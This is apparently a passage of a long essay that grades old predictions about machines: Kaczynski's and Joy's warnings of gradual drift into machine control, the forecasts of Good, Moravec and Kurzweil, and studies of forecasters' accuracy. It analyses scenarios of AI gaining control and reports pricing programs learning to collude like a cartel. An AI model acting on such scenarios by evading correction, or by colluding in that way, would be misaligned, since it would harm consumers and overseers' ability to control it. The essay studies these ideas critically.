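Texas came closer to losing its means of recovery. Its grid has only weak links to the rest of the country. During a severe freeze in February 2021, the operators cut power to millions of homes because they were less than five minutes from losing the entire grid. The state later counted 246 deaths from the storm. The cold also damaged equipment needed to restart the grid. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, nine of the 13 main generators meant to restart it after a total failure had trouble at some point during the freeze. Nobody knows how long a restart would have taken, but fuel and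 crews could still have come from other states.

In every large outage so far, people have recovered with help from systems outside it that still worked. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, and Puerto Rico received generators from the mainland. None of these cases shows how people would manage if the neighboring grids failed at the same time as the factories that make spare parts and the ships that carry them. A very strong solar storm might damage large transformers on more than one continent, and manufacturers can need a year or more to build a replacement even when they have power.

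## Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Joy, 1995 to 2000: drift into machine control

Theodore Kaczynski feared that machines would work so well that people would become too dependent on them to turn them off. This differs from the problem in a blackout or a network failure, when everyone wants the machines working again.

### One passage and its readers

Kaczynski taught mathematics at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. His bombs killed three people and hurt nearly two dozen others over 17 years, according to Time's *The Unabomber Sixteen Bombs Seventeen Years* (2013). In 1995 he threatened to send another bomb unless The New York Times or The Washington Post printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), which he had signed "FC". The Attorney General and the FBI director recommended publication, and the Post printed it that September. His brother David read it, suspected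 that Kaczynski had written it and went to the FBI through a lawyer.

Ray Kurzweil quoted a long passage from Kaczynski's manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and named its author only on the next page. He thought Kaczynski had described the dangers of technology well, but that a return to nature was unworkable with so many people on the planet. Joy (2000), in his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, recalls how much the passage troubled him when he read it in a preprint of Kurzweil's book. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it. He began handing friends the book and watching their reactions when they discovered who had written the passage.

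Neither Kaczynski's crimes nor the interest two eminent technologists took in the passage affects whether it is true. He supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can. People then either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them. In the first case, he thinks people might "drift into a position of such dependence" that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He does not expect people to surrender power or machines to seize it.

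If people keep control, Kaczynski expects a tiny elite to run the large machines and no longer need anyone else's labor. The elite might kill everyone else, use propaganda to lower the birth rate, or look after people so thoroughly that they become like domestic animals. Samuel Butler had also pictured people as domestic animals in his 1863 account of the future.

Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but Kaczynski thought people would lose control through the same gradual adjustment.

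### From better decisions to no choice

The argument has several steps, and they have fared differently.

| Step | Position in late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do everything better than people | Not true, especially of physical work | None: this is a condition, and it is unmet |
| Machines' decisions bring better results | True of many narrow decisions, false of others | Partly happened |
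| People let machines make more of their decisions | True, and still increasing | Happened |
| Running the system becomes too complex for people | True of some fast or intricate tasks | Partly happened |
| Turning the machines off would amount to suicide | True of computers as a whole, seldom of any one system | Partly happened |
| Machines are in effective control | People still correct, replace and scrap them | Not yet testable |

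AI systems now outperform most people at mathematics, programming and much other desk work, but no machine can do everything that a plumber or a nurse does. Kaczynski's condition, that machines surpass people at everything, is therefore unmet. However, he expected people to hand over more decisions as machines became more intelligent, so the drift could begin long before that condition is met, and the middle steps of his argument can be tested now.

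Research partly supports his claim that machines' decisions bring better results than people's. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with those of a formula or statistical rule, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. But a machine's decisions can also be much worse than those of the staff it replaces, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

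People have handed over more decisions since 1995. Software approves or blocks card payments in less than a second and chooses which posts billions of people see. Language models now give advice on almost any subject. In 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, who included economists at OpenAI, found that people asked for information or advice in about half of their messages to ChatGPT, and asked it to produce something in about 40 percent. People who ask for advice can still ignore it, but businesses seem to delegate more. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that businesses handed Claude a whole task in 77 percent of the use it sampled, compared with about half of the conversations on its chatbot. Many of those tasks were programming, though, and a company that has Claude write its code may still decide for itself what to build.

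Deference can also fade. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a statistical risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their practice at first but gradually returned to their old habits.

Kaczynski thought people would defer to machines simply because the results were better, which leaves out cost. The Australian government automated its debt checks to save money and kept the scheme for years although the results were bad. If institutions hand over decisions because machines are cheap, poor results may not be enough to make them take the decisions back. Kaczynski therefore gave the people delegating too much credit, and the drift is somewhat more likely than he argued.

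His claim about complexity mixes detailed decisions with decisions about what a system should do. The F-16 fighter, which first flew in 1974, is unstable by design, and its control system constantly corrects its flight because no pilot could react quickly enough. But the pilot still decides where to go. Many systems now make detailed decisions that people could not make in time, including trading programs and the software that routes internet traffic. Machines would be in control only if people were also unable to judge what such systems should be for, or whether they were doing it well. That has happened in some cases, as with Horizon's false shortfalls, but not across a whole society.

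Turning off every computer at once would kill many people, because hospitals, waterworks and food distribution rely on them. But people can override one computer without turning off the rest. The Dutch gave up their voting machines, and a week without satellite navigation would cost Britain a great deal of money without destroying the country. Similarly, people can't live without a water supply, but they can dismiss the managers of a waterworks and replace its pumps one at a time.

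Dependence turns into machine control only if people can't correct or replace a system without interrupting its service. That might happen if only other machines understood the system well enough to repair it, and people couldn't check their work. Kaczynski wrote only that such a stage "may be reached", and he gave no date.

### Joy's deadlines

Joy did give dates, and two of them have passed. He expected the breakthrough to molecular assemblers "within the next 20 years", or by 2020. These machines, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in 1986, would build almost any product molecule by molecule, and some could also copy themselves. Joy feared that self-copying assemblers might escape from a laboratory and reduce all living things to dust, a disaster that nanotechnologists called "gray goo". Chemists have since made molecules that can perform simple assembly steps, but nobody has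 built anything close to a general assembler. The grade is "did not happen", although Joy said only that the breakthrough was quite likely.

He also expected molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as the parts of a circuit, to become "enormously lucrative within this decade". A physicist had told him in 1999 that the technology was now practical, and this changed his mind about nanotechnology in general. In 2002 an inquiry found that Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, had fabricated data, including results on transistors made from single molecules. Molecular electronics did not become lucrative that decade either. Chipmakers were still etching their circuits into silicon in 2010, and they still are.

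Joy's third forecast was that by 2030 manufacturers could probably mass-produce machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers" of 2000. He reached this by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At the time, people often assumed that computing power doubled every 18 months. Over 30 years that gives

2^(30 / 1.5) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000.

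A fast home computer of 2000 had a Pentium III processor running at one gigahertz. A fast one in 2026 might have Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in early 2025. The improvement depends heavily on what one measures. (The figures for calculations are the theoretical maximum.)

| Measure | Home computer, 2000 | Machine in use in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | 1 gigahertz | 5.7 gigahertz | About 6 times |
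| Memory | 128 megabytes | 32 gigabytes | 256 times |
| 32-bit calculations per second | 4 billion | 105 trillion | About 26,000 times |
| Calculations per second, using 4-bit numbers in 2026 | 4 billion | 3.35 quadrillion | About 840,000 times |
| 32-bit calculations per second, one data-center rack | 4 billion | 5.8 quadrillion | About 1.4 million times |

Clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated, so manufacturers made chips that do many calculations at once. This speeds up graphics and AI but does little for programs that must run their steps in order. The figure of 840,000 is generous because it relies on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, enough for some AI calculations but too few for most others. Nvidia's figure also applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

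The 32-bit comparison is the fairest for a home computer. An increase of 26,000 times in 26 years is nearly 15 doublings, or one every 21 months. At that pace, the increase would reach about 126,000 times by 2030, roughly an eighth of what Joy expected.

A single rack of Nvidia's data-center processors is already more than a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000, and companies buy these racks by the thousand. Joy wrote "machines", so taken literally, his forecast has come true early. But a rack costs millions of dollars and uses as much electricity as about a hundred American homes. Joy based his figure on progress in chips, which suggests he meant ordinary computers, and for those the claim is "not yet testable".

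Joy inferred from this computing power that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and he thought robots that make improved copies of themselves would be only a small step further. Both claims are "not yet testable".

### Good's century and Moravec's animals

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, put a date on such a machine before Joy did. He wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

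The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's dated forecast "did not happen". His claim about what such a machine would do is conditional and remains "not yet testable".

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted that general-purpose robots would have the mental power of a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human being by 2040. He expected the 2010 robots to do many jobs around a house or factory, and the 2020 generation to learn new ones from experience. Shops sold robot vacuum cleaners in 2010 and better ones in 2020, but neither generation that Moravec predicted arrived on time. The 2030 and 2040 dates are still ahead.

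Moravec's hardware forecast did much better. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s. The RTX 5090 performs 105 trillion calculations per second, which is close to his figure, although a calculation on a graphics card is not quite the same as an instruction. If his estimate of the brain was right, enough computing power for a humanlike robot arrived on schedule without the robot itself. Joy's inference from computing power to intelligent robots therefore needs more support than he gave it.

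Joy quotes a passage in which Moravec explains how robots might displace people without attacking them. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec compared this with the extinction of most South American marsupials after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He thought governments could postpone human displacement, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output. This prediction also can't be tested until robots can outcompete people.

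Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another. Their comparison of experts with non-experts is less reliable because, as AI Impacts points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, several forecasters, including Good and Moravec, appear in the data as both.

### Three ways to score Kurzweil

Kurzweil attached dates to so many forecasts that readers can calculate a success rate. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked two groups of volunteers to judge the forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The first group judged 172 statements about 2009 for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), and unfavorable verdicts, at 46 percent, slightly outnumbered favorable ones. The second group was harsher, with 30 percent of verdicts favorable and 57 percent unfavorable. Armstrong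 still thought Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because a specific claim about technology has much less than a 50 percent chance of coming true by luck.

The forecasts for 2019 did worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, and 34 assessors made 3,078 judgments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, which add up to 101 because of rounding. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how trivial a forecast was. The statement they judged most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The failures included a forecast of telephone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room.

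The software engineer Dan Luu found an accuracy of only 7 percent, mainly because he graded a different list by a stricter rule. One of Kurzweil's business partners had cited a list on Wikipedia as evidence that 86 percent of the forecasts were right. Luu went through the same list, which covers several books and deadlines from 1985 onward, and accepted 4 of the 59 items he could grade:

4 / 59 ≈ 6.8%.

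Counting three doubtful items as correct would raise the score to 7 of 62, or 11 percent. Luu gave no credit for near misses, and he marked a forecast joined by "and" as false if any part of it was wrong. Kurzweil had written that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the book-sized computers existed, so Luu marked the forecast false, though a more lenient assessor might have called it weakly false or even weakly true.

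Luu also objects to reading Armstrong's 12 percent as the share of forecasts that came true, because it is the share of votes that were "true". If ten people grade the same ten forecasts and each approves a different one, 10 percent of the votes are "true" even though every forecast has nine votes against it. When Luu averaged the votes for each statement, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true".

He is right about the 12 percent, but averaging also reduces the number of clear failures, because a few dissenting votes are enough to pull a statement away from either end of the scale. Only 32 statements, or 30 percent, rounded to "false", although 52 percent of the votes were "false". The safest conclusion from Armstrong's data is that unfavorable verdicts outnumbered favorable ones by almost three to one.

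### Right, but late

Some of Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 have since come true. He had forecast that computers would create their own work in every field of the arts, including music. Luu marked this false for 2019, though he considered it arguably true in a technical sense. Image generators became widely available in 2022 and convincing song generators soon afterwards. As of 2026, anyone with a phone can generate a picture, a poem or a short film.

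Another forecast has only partly come true. Kurzweil expected a growing number of people to believe that their computers were conscious, and experts to dismiss the idea that a machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. Some chatbot users now believe that chatbots are conscious. But in 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time.

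Kurzweil forecast that most teaching would take place at a distance. This was true in many countries in spring 2020, because of the pandemic, until schools reopened.

A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that Kurzweil was better at predicting software than hardware or biology. The later record mostly supports this. Carbon nanotube chips have not replaced silicon, and no country bars people from driving themselves on highways. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu notes that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

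The grades for 2019 stand, because a forecast that comes true late has still missed its date. But an error of three to five years is not large for a twenty-year forecast, and someone who ignored computer-made art because Kurzweil had missed his deadline would have been surprised in 2022. Forecasts of machine control could also come true late. Good was wrong about the twentieth century, but we can infer little from his missed deadline about the middle of the twenty-first.

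### The reply from Xerox

Two researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists had expected nuclear apocalypse. Both had overlooked the protesters, regulators, worried neighbors and treaties that together greatly slowed the technology. Genetically modified crops were already meeting similar resistance.

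They also thought that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first few were easy. Arithmetic supports them. If an outcome needs five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A reader who finds each step plausible may therefore believe the conclusion too readily. The calculation can also understate the conclusion's probability, because a sceptic can split any argument into so many steps that the result looks tiny.

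Their criticism fits Joy's self-copying machines better than it fits Kaczynski's drift. Kaczynski did include society, because he argued that people and institutions would keep choosing the machine when it works better. Protest and regulation could interrupt this drift, but they are most likely when a technology visibly frightens people, and each decision to delegate looks sensible at the time.

Brown and Duguid were right that useful molecular machines of the kind Joy feared were probably decades away. They were less accurate about AI, writing that robots could not learn in any significant way and would lack common sense for a long time. Within about twenty years, programs that learned from huge amounts of text could hold a conversation on most subjects. Brown and Duguid also thought artificial life would be no threat to society until it could, among other things, enter a debate, take a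 class, survive a committee meeting or "engineer a cartel". In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that simple pricing programs could learn, without communicating with each other, to keep prices above the competitive level, which is much of what a cartel does.

### Did Joy's warning stop the assemblers?

Brown and Duguid expected Joy's warning to help prevent what he feared. They thought Thomas Malthus's warnings had helped prevent famine, and H. G. Wells's had helped prevent technology from crushing society. But they gave no evidence that people acted because of either man's warnings, and farmers had good reasons to grow more food whether or not they had read Malthus.

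The American government started its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 amid talk of Drexler's machines, but the program never pursued them. Nanotechnology instead became mostly a branch of materials science, with products such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. Pethokoukis, who wants faster technological progress, regrets this outcome and suggests in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that it was "possibly due to concerns" like Joy's.

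Drexler made a similar complaint in 2004. He wrote that the scientists who led the field tried to exclude his version of it because they feared that public alarm would threaten their funding. He had an obvious interest in this explanation. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley had also raised a scientific objection in 2001, arguing that assemblers could not work because their mechanical fingers would be too thick to handle single atoms and would stick to them. President Clinton had announced the initiative in January 2000, three months before Joy's essay appeared, so Joy could have influenced how officials spent the money but not their decision to start.

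Even if Joy did divert some of the funding, his forecast would be self-defeating only if assemblers would otherwise have been feasible by 2020. Brown and Duguid, who had worked with Drexler at Xerox, wrote in 2000 that nobody had explained in detail how to turn his simulations into a practical device. China, Japan and several European countries, which had no need to share American fears, have since spent heavily on nanotechnology, and none has built an assembler.

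## What the scored cases have in common and how they differ

The sixteen claims below come from the cases between Butler and Kaczynski. The last four don't concern any of the four outcomes, but they help show which kinds of prediction tend to succeed.

| Author and year | Claim | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | People depend on machines more and more | Dependence | None | Happened |
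| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Institutions cannot remove computers they have built into their work | Dependence | None | Partly happened |
| Kaczynski, 1995 | Turning the machines off would amount to suicide | Dependence | None | Partly happened |
| Wiener, 1960 | Fast machines do serious harm before people can work out what is wrong | Understanding or skill | None | Happened |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Institutions rely on programs that nobody can explain | Understanding or skill | None | Partly happened |
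| Bainbridge, 1983 | People who mostly watch a machine lose their skill and handle emergencies badly | Understanding or skill | If they get too little practice | Happened |
| Forster, 1909 | The system that supplies everything fails and nobody can repair it | Collapse | If society runs on one machine | Not yet testable |
| Yourdon, 1998 | New York, Chicago and other cities resemble Beirut, and the federal government fails | Collapse | January 2000 | Did not happen |
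| North, late 1990s | The world's banks crash | Collapse | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Butler, 1863 | Machines hold real supremacy over the world | Machine control | None | Not yet testable |
| Wiener, 1960 | Learning machines program the launch of a nuclear war | Machine control | None | Not yet testable |
| Kaczynski, 1995 | People have no practical choice but to accept machines' decisions | Machine control | If machines do everything better than people | Not yet testable |
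| Forster, 1909 | People see and hear anyone on earth with a handheld device | None of the four | None | Happened |
| Forster, 1909 | People see little point in travelling | None of the four | Once travel is fast | Did not happen |
| Wiener, 1949 | Automatic factories cause critical unemployment | None of the four | 1959 to 1969 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine exists | None of the four | End of the twentieth century | Did not happen |

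### How far the choice of claims matters

Predictions of dependence and of lost understanding or skill have done best. Of the six in the table, three came true and three partly came true. Both dated predictions of collapse failed. Forster's prediction of collapse and all three claims about machine control are untested.

Scoring other claims would have changed some of these counts. Ellul's claim that a community can no longer refuse a dam is also about dependence, and it failed. Carr's prediction of a general mental decline would have added an untestable claim about skill. Forster's idea that the means of repair can fail along with the system has partly come true, so it would have added a partial success for collapse. The count for machine control would hardly change, because none of these writers set a date for it. Good and Moravec gave dates only for the machines' arrival.

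Nor are these sixteen independent tests. They come from nine people, and Yourdon and North were wrong about the same event.

The choice of authors is a bigger problem. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* responds to the economist Tyler Cowen's challenge to find out how well past thinkers predicted the future, excluding those who are famous for getting big things right. People still reprint Butler's letter and Forster's story largely because both seem to have come true, but remember North and Yourdon's forecasts because those failed. These biases skew the record in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

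Readers who search enough old fiction can also find a story that seems to have predicted almost anything. In the comments on *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader complains that futurists failed to predict home computers and the web. Another replies that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" described networked home computers and something like Google. A third objects that the pulp magazines printed so many stories that one of them would fit nearly any invention. If 10,000 stories each had a one in a thousand chance of resembling the future, about ten would look prophetic even without any foresight.

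### Direction and date

All four claims in the table that set a calendar deadline failed, and the four that came true had no deadline. Wiener and Good were at least right about the direction of change. Machines did take over much factory work, and they have been catching up with people at intellectual work. Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were also too early rather than simply wrong. *Futurism's Track Record* gives the same impression, based on wide reading rather than a count, that futurists judge fairly well what will become feasible but expect it too soon.

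Some exceptions were wrong about more than timing, and others got the timing right. Forster had the direction of travel wrong, and nobody has come close to building Joy's molecular assemblers. Yourdon and North were also wrong rather than early, because a dozen American cities have not come to resemble Beirut since 2000. Wiener's friends gave a correct range of dates for master-level chess, and Moravec was about right on when cheap computers would reach a given speed. Both of those forecasts concerned a measurable ability that was already improving.

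Chance accounts for part of the pattern. A blind guess about whether something will increase or decrease is right half the time, but a blind guess about which of the next five decades an event will happen in is right only a fifth of the time, even if the event is certain to happen in one of them. Forecasters who know nothing should therefore do better on direction than on date, and only a larger gap than this would be evidence of insight.

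### Devices and their effects

Forster and Wiener both predicted a technology better than they predicted its effects. Forster foresaw the video call but not that people who had it would keep flying. Wiener expected automatic machinery, but he did not foresee what would happen to employment. Two examples are weak evidence of a pattern, but the results of a larger study also suggest it.

In 2022 Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb to score predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because he remembered their forecasts. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction, and left out their fiction. Its staff and contractors marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and noted whether it was about what a technology could do or how technology would interact with the economy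 or culture.

The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. The figures for economy and culture come from subtracting the technology predictions from the total.

| Writer | All predictions correct | What technology could do | Economy and culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
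| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

All three predicted technology more accurately than its effects. Together they were right on 51 percent of their predictions about technology and 35 percent of those about its effects. The gap could partly reflect how people write about society, since a vague claim about culture is harder to mark right than a claim that a machine will exist.

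Another reader of *Futurism's Track Record* describes an older example, airships. People wrote about them for some two centuries before anyone built a practical one, and expected them to capture cities and sink navies. Once built, airships were bad at nearly everything people had planned for them, because of details such as wind drag and the strength of the frame.

Bainbridge is the main exception, because she correctly predicted an effect on people. But her subject was a single operator at a control panel, whose behavior psychologists could already observe. Forster and Wiener tried to predict how millions of people, who could also respond to one another, would rearrange their lives. Wiener was also wrong about a device, the artificial senses that his factories needed.

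### Repair and adaptation

Forster, Yourdon and North gave too little weight to what people do when something breaks. In real outages, people have fallen back on older methods and gotten help from neighboring systems. Wiener made a similar mistake about the economy in 1949, because most displaced workers eventually found other jobs.

Luu, whose strict grading gave Kurzweil's predictions 7 percent, also discusses the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Farmers adopted more productive varieties of wheat and rice, and famine killed far fewer people than he had predicted. Ehrlich later changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s". Writers who want people to act have little reason to discuss how well people might cope without acting.

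But people can repair a failure only if they notice it and have time to act. Knight Capital's staff had too little time, and the British hospitals that misjudged the risk of Down's syndrome noticed nothing for months. Wiener's 1960 claim succeeded because it was about harm that happens faster than people can repair it. Bainbridge's succeeded because she asked whether the person called on to make the repair would still be able to. The forecasters who underestimated adaptation mostly wrote about failures that everyone would see and that left time to respond.

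### Larger studies of forecasters

Karnofsky thinks the three novelists' record looks "fine". He found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid but hard to judge, and Heinlein bad, and he would call the three together mediocre but not hopeless. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb's own report, similarly concludes that they were neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky admits that no benchmark separates a fine score from a bad one. He also had a stake in the answer, because his argument that AI could make this the most important century relies on long-range forecasts having some value.

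Luu came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list so that he could not choose favorites, and he graded their predictions as written. Only Kurzweil, the physicist Michio Kaku and the business author Patrick Dixon had made enough clear predictions for a firm score. Kaku scored 3 percent and Dixon 10 percent. Most of the others were too vague or had set their dates too far ahead.

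Luu also accuses Karnofsky of rounding up. Arb put ambiguous predictions and near misses in one category, and Karnofsky left the whole category out, whereas Luu counts a near miss as a miss. Counting all of them as wrong would lower Asimov's score from 44 percent to

23 / 66 ≈ 35%,

and Clarke's from 47 to 40. That is too harsh, since some of these predictions were only unclear. Luu has a better case against some of the successes. Arb gave full marks to a statement that society "may well" make the fullest use of computers to foster creativity, and nothing that happened could have made this false. Even so, he accepts that the novelists did considerably better than the futurists on his list.

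Some of this disagreement arises because graders mark differently. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. Ten predictions appeared on both Arb's list and the model's, and seven of those received the same mark from both. Another model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, depending on the run, which shows that even deciding what counts as a prediction was difficult. The trial was small and used a simple prompt, but human graders also differ, as the two groups who marked Kurzweil's predictions did.

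Professional forecasters have not clearly done better than the novelists. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (not Norbert) published *The Year 2000*, perhaps the best-known product of the forecasting institutes of the time. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reports that about 80 percent of their forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50 percent in every other field. Overall about 45 percent were accurate, according to Karnofsky. He mentions two other reviews of technology forecasts, with accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent, but he had read only their abstracts and could not say how hard the predictions were.

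Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing easier to predict than other fields. It may have, but only for people who wrote at the right time. Kahn and Wiener had more than thirty years of fairly steady improvement ahead of them. Kurzweil relied on the same kind of trend in 1999, a few years before clock speeds stalled. A high score for computing in one period is therefore weak evidence about the next period, and about the effects of computers on people, which most of the warnings in this history concern.

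Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. Muehlhauser reads them as 90 to 95 percent confident in their forecasts, fewer than half of which came true. Karnofsky replies that overconfidence is a separate fault, and that someone who is right about 45 percent of interesting claims is still worth reading. He is right that it is a separate fault, but a reader in 1967 who trusted their confidence would have planned for many things that never happened.

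### Hit rates and difficulty

The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu reviewed his record. He usually waits for someone to make a wild claim, then bets against it. This takes good judgment, but as Luu points out, a person who forecasts this way will never predict a big change until it is almost certain. Heinlein did try to answer difficult questions, but he was right on only one of 17. Several of his successes were predictions that something impossible, such as time travel, would stay impossible.

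Muehlhauser's comparison with a naive method has a numerical form, which weather forecasters use. If the forecaster is right a share *h* of the time and the naive method a share *b*, then

skill = (h − b) / (1 − b).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the forecaster added nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person is right 90 percent of the time on questions where extending the trend gets 88 percent. Another is right only 30 percent of the time, on questions where the trend gets 5 percent. Their skill is

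(0.90 − 0.88) / 0.12 ≈ 0.17

(0.30 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.26.

The person who is usually wrong is the better forecaster.

Nobody knows *b* for old predictions, so Arb's scorers had to guess how far each one departed from the common opinion of its day. Their scale ran from 1, for something people generally knew, to 5, for something no trend suggested. In 2022 it was hard to say what had seemed obvious in 1964, especially for anyone who knew how things turned out.

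On that scale, Butler's prediction of growing dependence, Forster's blue plate and the fading of unused skills would probably rate a 3 at most. The more difficult successes in the table are Wiener's prediction that people might understand a fast machine too late and Bainbridge's that automation could leave operators least able to help when they were most needed. Both were about people failing to understand or handle a machine in time, rather than about machines taking over.

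The same caution applies to comparisons between studies. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' political and economic forecasts over many years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Asimov got nearly half of his predictions right at thirty years or more. But Asimov could choose his subjects and skip any he had no opinion on, while Tetlock's experts answered questions that somebody else had set.

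### How often alarms prove false

A low hit rate also matters less for a warning than for other forecasts. People keep smoke alarms that are mostly set off by cooking, because a fire does far more harm than a false alarm. It would still be useful to know how often serious warnings turn out to be unfounded, and the European Environment Agency, an EU body, has tried to find out.

For its 2001 report on early warnings, the agency asked industry for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but none was good enough to include. The year 2000 bug was one candidate for later study, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second report, covers only health and the environment, so the bug is not on its list.

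A literature search and interviews with experts turned up 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk was not there.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
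| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting against the risk would create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a corn disease. In 1976 a new flu strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 infected soldiers at an American army base. The timing of the outbreak fit several theories about when the next epidemic was due, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated before the program stopped. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine seems to have given a small number of people a paralyzing nerve disorder. Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was unreasonable given what scientists knew then.

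Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their data cannot support so strong a conclusion, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints, mostly from a few books critical of regulation, rather than a sample of warnings. The 5 percent figure (4 of 88) is therefore the share of complaints that survived their review. To learn how often warnings are false, one would have to start with all the warnings from some period, including forgotten ones, and check how each turned out.

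Their definition also removes many false warnings. One of the 11 cases without regulation is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no such link, yet it isn't a false alarm by their count because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but a parent who wanted to know whether to believe the warning would count it. If all 11 were unfounded, which is doubtful, and one left out the unsettled cases, the share would be

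(4 + 11) / (88 − 32) ≈ 27%.

Neither figure should be applied to warnings about machines. Most of the 88 cases concern a particular substance or product, which scientists could test on animals or study by comparing people who had used it with people who had not. Scientists can't use these methods to test a warning that a society will collapse. The study is better evidence for the narrower point that people are often too quick to call a warning false. The danger was real in 28 of the cases, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer.

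### What the better forecasters did

Bainbridge, and Wiener in his 1960 paper, explained how the harm would come about, so anyone could check their reasoning step by step against real accidents. A stated mechanism also helps to show whether a forecaster was right by luck. Dixon predicted that software would always have bugs, and it still does, but he thought this was because programmers would be too busy rewriting everything for new chips. That causes hardly any of the bugs that exist, so his success is no reason to trust his next forecast.

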